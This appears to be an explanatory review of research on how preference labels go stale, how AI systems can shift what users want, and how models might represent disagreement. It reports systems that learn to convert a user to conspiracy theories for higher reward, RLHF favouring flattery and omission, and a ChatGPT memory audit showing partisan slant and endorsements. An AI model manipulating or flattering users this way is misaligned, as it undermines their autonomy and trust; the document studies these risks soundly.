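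Asking people at different times can also show whether they still approve of an answer after acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments made during a conversation favour answers that please people immediately. Someone may like a diet plan on the day they receive it and think much less of it a month later, even though they still want the same things from a diet.

Training only on new labels could make a model lose behaviour that people still want. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating models, describes adding a term to the loss that keeps the new model close to earlier versions. This preserves behaviour that people still want, but it also makes the model slower to adapt to preferences that have changed.

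New labels may also bear the marks of the old model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal assistants learn their values and influence them in return. Each assistant updates its picture of the user by

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,M_t + \lambda V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the user's current values, $M_t$ is the assistant's estimate of them, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it learns. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, older values fade at the same rate as labels under a discount of 0.95. Because the assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate, an outdated estimate can hold back changes that would otherwise have happened. Labels collected from these users would then make old preferences look more stable than they would have been without the assistant. The study is based on equations and simulations, so it doesn't show how strong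 this effect is in real users.

### Tests on data with real dates

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real test of outdated labels. They trained models to predict real judgments, such as which jokes people would upvote. For five tasks, they trained one version only on earlier years and another on all years, then tested both on the same later items.

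The measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred item above a randomly chosen non-preferred one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the model predicted | Training data up to | Tested on | AUC lost by using only earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether news outlets picked up a press release | 2021 | 2022–23 | 0.066 |
| Upvotes for jokes | 2018 | 2019–20 | 0.042 |
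| Acceptance of papers at an AI conference | 2024 | 2025 | 0.011 |
| Which papers received a spotlight | 2024 | 2025 | 0.009 |
| Which BBC news articles did well | 2022 | 2023–24 | 0.007 |

Only the losses for press releases and jokes were statistically significant. The versions trained on earlier years also had less data (1,550 examples instead of 1,969 for press releases), which probably explains part of the loss. Some of the loss may also come from changes in subject matter rather than in people's preferences.

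The researchers also tested models that scored each text against a list of criteria. Most did almost as well when the researchers set the criteria's weights using only data from earlier years. This may mean that general criteria go out of date more slowly than the details a model picks up from examples. But the researchers had drawn up the criteria using data from all years, which made the test easier.

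*SIFT* (2026), a study of search filters on the travel site Airbnb, found that for most guests, the filter they used most changed from one year to the next. Some began searching for more bedrooms, and others for a crib. Across all guests, the share of searches with a given filter that led to a booking changed much less. If chatbot preferences behave similarly, a model of one person's tastes needs recent data, while a general model can safely use older data.

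None of these studies tested NS-DPO. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of it with ordinary DPO on preference labels that people gave at known dates over several years.

### What developers disclose

Developers collect new preference data, but they rarely say how much old data they keep or how they weight it. *Decoding Alignment*, which reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, found that accounts of data collection became less detailed as new models came out. Anthropic's documents for later Claude models, for example, mention using outside data-work companies but don't give the amount of preference data. The review's ten questions about each developer's process didn't cover when the labels were collected or how often the developer replaced them.

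*Command A* (2025), the report on a model from Cohere, gives more detail than most. Cohere trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality examples that a group of existing reward models had relabelled, then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. Relabelling can bring old data up to date if the existing reward models learned from recent choices. If they learned from old ones, the new labels will still reflect old preferences.

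## Which preferences should a model follow when people change or disagree?

New labels show what people prefer now, but not whether a model should follow those preferences. That question is hardest when the model helped to change the preferences.

Suppose Maya opposes free buses in March. She uses a chatbot most days and often asks it about local transport. By June she supports free buses and gives her highest ratings to answers that argue for them.

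A model that followed her earlier preferences would keep giving her the case against. This would protect her from being talked into changing her mind, but also ignore anything she had learned, such as how much the city spends on collecting fares. People sometimes want their earlier preferences to take priority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

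Following her latest preferences would respect the person using the chatbot today. But her change of mind would then count as a success however it came about, even if the chatbot had never mentioned what free buses would cost.

Averaging Maya's views from March to June would produce a roughly neutral view, which she may never have held. The average would also depend on when the developer started counting.

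Her reflective preferences are those she would have after hearing both sides and taking time to think. Many people would find this standard the most appealing, but nobody can observe such preferences directly. Someone has to decide what she should hear and for how long, and that person's politics could affect the result.

### When the model can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues put the problem into mathematics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single fixed reward function scores everything the model does. In their version, the person has a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state comes with its own reward function. The model's actions can change the state. Its total score over $H$ steps is

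$$U = r_\theta(1) + r_\theta(2) + \dots + r_\theta(H)$$

Here $r_\theta(t)$ is the score a person in state $\theta$ would give the model's action at step $t$ and its result. The formula's output depends on which $\theta$ goes into it.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob hates conspiracy theories and scores them −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them +100. If doing nothing is worth zero and Bob's state at each moment supplies the score, showing him conspiracy theories for $k$ steps earns

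$$-100 + 100(k-1) = 100(k-2)$$

A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that in simple cases where a person can change once and can't change back, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if doing so raises the long-run score. The comparison is between the average long-run score after the change and the best available without it.

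They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Result if Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him, given three or more steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores what he thought before |
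| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people improve on their natural path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, with any influence on him forbidden | Leaves him alone | Often allows almost nothing |
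| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses harm that appears later |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of Bob's | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob's | Leaves him alone | May forbid useful help |

Initial reward can lead a model to influence people even though it gives the model no credit for changing their preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A model that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him in that life despite his unhappiness.

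Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because readers would later lose trust in the website.

ParetoUD is the strictest of the eight. It allows a policy (a rule for how the model acts) only if every version of the person would do at least as well as under inaction:

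$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ according to state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making another worse off. In Maya's case, any answer that moved her towards free buses might fail the test because her March self would object, and an answer that moved her back might fail too.

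Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles final reward, since annotators judge an answer after it has affected them. Training can then favour flattery, a confident tone or leaving out awkward information, if these win annotators over. Collecting new labels may not help, because someone the model has persuaded will ask for more of the same. Giving recent labels more weight would also reduce the influence of the March ratings, the only record of what Maya thought before.

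The examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often this would happen. They also assume that the system has complete information about everyone's preferences and how they change. Developers know much less, which makes choosing an objective harder.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The scores in Bob's example would be the same if, instead of conspiracy theories, it involved a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point with alternative stories of their own, and conclude that we can't always identify the right objective from the mathematics alone. Changing people may be the whole purpose of a tutor or therapy chatbot.

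The difference must lie in how the change happened. Maya's new view seems legitimate if the chatbot gave her accurate figures, included the case against and left her free to check, but illegitimate if it flattered her or left out the cost. One practical test is to show her what the chatbot left out and ask whether she still holds her new view. The test can fail, since a person may come to approve of the persuasion along with the conclusion. It needs only a record of the conversations, though a chosen answer and a rejected answer aren't enough.

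### Do chatbots change what people say?

In r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, comments became slightly more partisan and slightly more polite after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after the release and from the same months a year earlier. It scores each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021.

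Comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the left, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the right. These shifts are tiny on this scale, but they are enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The partisan shift occurred mostly among people who commented less often. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Comments that looked AI-assisted leaned towards the view of whatever they were replying to. This strengthens shared views when people reply to their own side and softens disagreement when they reply to the other side. The researchers found that the strengthening effect was much larger.

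This explanation is shakier than the overall trend. The AI detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human-written, although three of the four periods studied came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted, a share that doesn't depend on how many people were using AI. The trend itself passed several checks. For example, the researchers found no similar polarization when they pretended ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier. But something else that changed in December 2022 could still have contributed.

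Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed. What people post still matters for preference data, because if they post AI-assisted comments, a reward model trained on recent Reddit threads learns partly from another model's text.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that users and models influence each other in a loop. Maya tells the chatbot what she thinks, and its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. When the new version repeats her view, she takes this as independent confirmation, so the same evidence counts twice, both in her belief and in the model.

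In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and otherwise reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition isn't automatically met for a chatbot with millions of users. Fact-checking and other outside evidence could also break the circle.

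The theorem applies to questions of fact. A question of values, such as whether buses should be free, may have no true answer, so for those questions the researchers look for a loss of variety instead.

They first looked for it in simulations. One hundred simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them, and opinions on all four topics bunched near one extreme. But GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played all the people and the authority, and its instructions set how much each person trusted the authority. The result may reflect that model's behavior more than how real people would behave.

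The researchers then measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were in WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, which is the pattern a feedback loop would produce. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six versions of the test pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not ($p = 0.07$).

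Users could also have changed what they used the chatbot for. Someone who starts asking only for help with essays will mention fewer ideas, even if their views haven't changed. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomized experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

### Asking again later

One way to get closer to people's reflective preferences is to ask them again after they have used an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* presents a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away. If a related email arrives later, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, the extension shows them the conversation again and asks whether their rating has changed.

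Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

Trust was the only one of five qualities that changed by a statistically significant amount, and it barely met the threshold ($p = 0.045$), so the change could be due to chance. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the result wasn't significant, which suggests that only a few people made them. Being asked to reconsider may also have made participants more critical, and the researchers can't rule out hindsight.

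A person who lowers a rating after finding an error still wants the same things from an answer, so such changes aren't preference drift.

Delayed ratings would help less with Maya, because no later event will show her that she was wrong about free buses. A developer could ask her again after she has spent a month without the chatbot or read the best case against her new view. If she returns to her earlier view, her June ratings were a poor guide to what she thinks on reflection.

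### Three ways to represent disagreement

Other residents never agreed with Maya. Suppose 62% of them support free buses and 38% don't. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to represent such a split instead of giving everyone the majority's answer.

The model can show the range of reasonable views. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. The model would give the case for free buses, the case for spending the money on more frequent ones and perhaps the case for cheaper fares. Someone has to decide which views count as reasonable, and models already treat political views unevenly. *POW* (2025) found that most models it tested couldn't or wouldn't argue for authoritarian positions or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. They more readily argued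 for left-liberal views, even quite extreme ones. The range of positions that Meta's Llama models would argue for widened between versions 2 and 4, to as much as half of the political space measured.

Prompting a model for several views may be enough to get them. On health questions, *VITAL* (2025) found that prompting covered more of the relevant values than ModPlural, a more elaborate method designed to represent different values.

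Covering more views doesn't guarantee that an answer will seem neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which coverage and political neutrality had a moderate negative correlation. An answer can mention every view and still present one more favorably than the others. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works that tested coverage against real people's views, and none that did so separately for a particular country or subgroup.

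A model can also answer from the perspective of a stated group, which researchers call steerable pluralism. For example, a driver could ask how drivers see free buses. Models trained with a subreddit's name answer for that community in a similar way. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had a model guess a group's answers to a set of questions and search for the guesses that best predicted one another. They then used these guesses as examples when asking the model new questions.

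On American political questions, the method predicted the majority answers of Democrats, Republicans and Independents 81.9% of the time. Using real survey answers as examples did no better, at 81.0%. But the gain over just naming the group was significant only for Democrats and Republicans. Independents are presumably harder to predict because they have less in common. In a similar test with countries, predictions improved for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil.

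Finally, a model can match the population's spread, or distributional pluralism. If 100 residents asked for a yes or no, about 62 would get a yes. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on survey percentages with the loss

$$-\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

where $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of people who choose answer $v$ to question $x$, and $Q(v \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving it. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, so full training on the bus question would settle at 62%, unlike standard preference tuning, which can turn the same majority into 99%. On questions left out of training, the average distance from Americans' answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match.

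Matching the spread suits a researcher who wants to forecast a local vote. It suits Maya less well, because she would get a one-sided answer chosen more or less at random. Training can also have side effects. When Jo trained the model to match answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

### Choosing an answer that both sides accept

A developer still has to decide which of these approaches to use, and on which questions. Through public deliberation, it could give that decision to a panel of randomly chosen residents. They would hear evidence and arguments from both sides, then try to agree on principles such as "give the cost whenever you describe a benefit". Their conclusions would be closer to reflective preferences than a quick choice between two answers.

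But whoever writes the briefing material gains influence over the result, and a panel of a hundred may include nobody from a small group the decision affects. Principles also go out of date, so the developer would need to hold new panels.

Another approach is to test finished answers on people who disagree. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. Writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two sides' average approval of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, they choose

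$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \big|s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\big|$$

An answer is in $\mathcal{P}(x)$ only if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. This rules out answers that both sides dislike equally, such as a refusal that satisfies neither.

In one study, 7,434 Americans each gave their own position on four of 20 issues and rated one AI answer on each. Approval scores range from 0 to 1.

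| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default was almost perfectly even, but the two-paragraph answer did better with both sides and was the best choice under the rule on 60% of the issues.

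Each side's approval was about 8% lower for the two-paragraph answer than for one that argued only that side's case. Abortion was the hardest issue, with conservatives' approval falling by 26%. Some people rejected the idea of balance itself, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

These figures may understate how much people want an answer that agrees with them, because participants rated answers to questions that other people had posted on Reddit. Someone may approve of a balanced answer to a stranger and still prefer a chatbot that takes their side in private. People's approval could also change, so the same answer might need retesting in a few years.

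### The costs of adapting to people

Adapting to a group can mean stereotyping its members. Mahbub and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the group's majority answer. If 55% of Democrats hold a view, a model with a perfect score attributes it to all of them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using group labels to define and check whom a model represents, without assuming that each group has a single viewpoint.

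Small groups face particular risks. A model that matches the public's spread of opinion will express hostility to a minority about as often as the public does. A model that adapts to each user's group has to know or guess what that group is, and a stored guess about someone's religion or sexuality could be dangerous if it reached an employer or a government. Approval from both sides doesn't protect a minority that is too small to affect either side's average. People who can't drive, for example, might be such a minority even if they depend on the buses more than anyone.

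Adapting a model to individual users also encourages flattery and political slant, even when they haven't asked it to take their side. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton University researchers in the last four days before the November midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked the same political questions in each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), with no information about which setting had produced it.

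ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, so the researchers asked twice under each setting and subtracted this ordinary variation from the difference between the settings. That left a memory effect of 0.12 standard deviations. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

Most people wouldn't notice a shift of that size in a single answer, but a few differences were obvious. For example, ChatGPT gave a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy an answer rated neutral with memory off, but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The raters found only two outright endorsements in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

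The results are preliminary, and AI raters can have political leanings of their own. A constant leaning would mostly cancel out, because the comparison is between answers to the same person. The audit didn't test whether the slant affected anyone's vote.

### One default for everyone?

These costs are the main argument for giving everyone the same default on contested political questions. A shared default doesn't require the model to know who is asking, and outsiders can test it once to learn what everyone sees. Stray and colleagues add that one source trusted by opposing groups is better than several sources each trusted by one group. They consider it a public good to have some widely trusted neutral models, though they don't want every model to be neutral.

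One objection to a shared default is that somebody has to choose it, and ordinary training can let a modest majority of annotators do so. Any slant in the default also reaches everyone. In the formula that Qiu and colleagues use, lock-in becomes easier as more people exchange views with the same system. With a single user, lock-in would require the weight the user gives the system's views and the weight the system gives the user's to multiply to more than 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's views more weight than its own. The researchers still warn that personal chatbots could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

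Defenders of a shared default can reply that the developer could choose an answer both sides accept, rather than the majority's, and keep testing it. But no default will satisfy everyone who thinks an issue has only one defensible side.

A shared default also needn't apply to everything. Little is lost if Maya gets short answers and her neighbour gets long ones. If Maya wants the strongest case for free buses, she can ask for it, and she'll know the answer is one-sided because she asked. The slant in the Princeton audit is harder to defend on these grounds, because the questions were the same with memory on and off and didn't ask for an answer that favoured the user's party.
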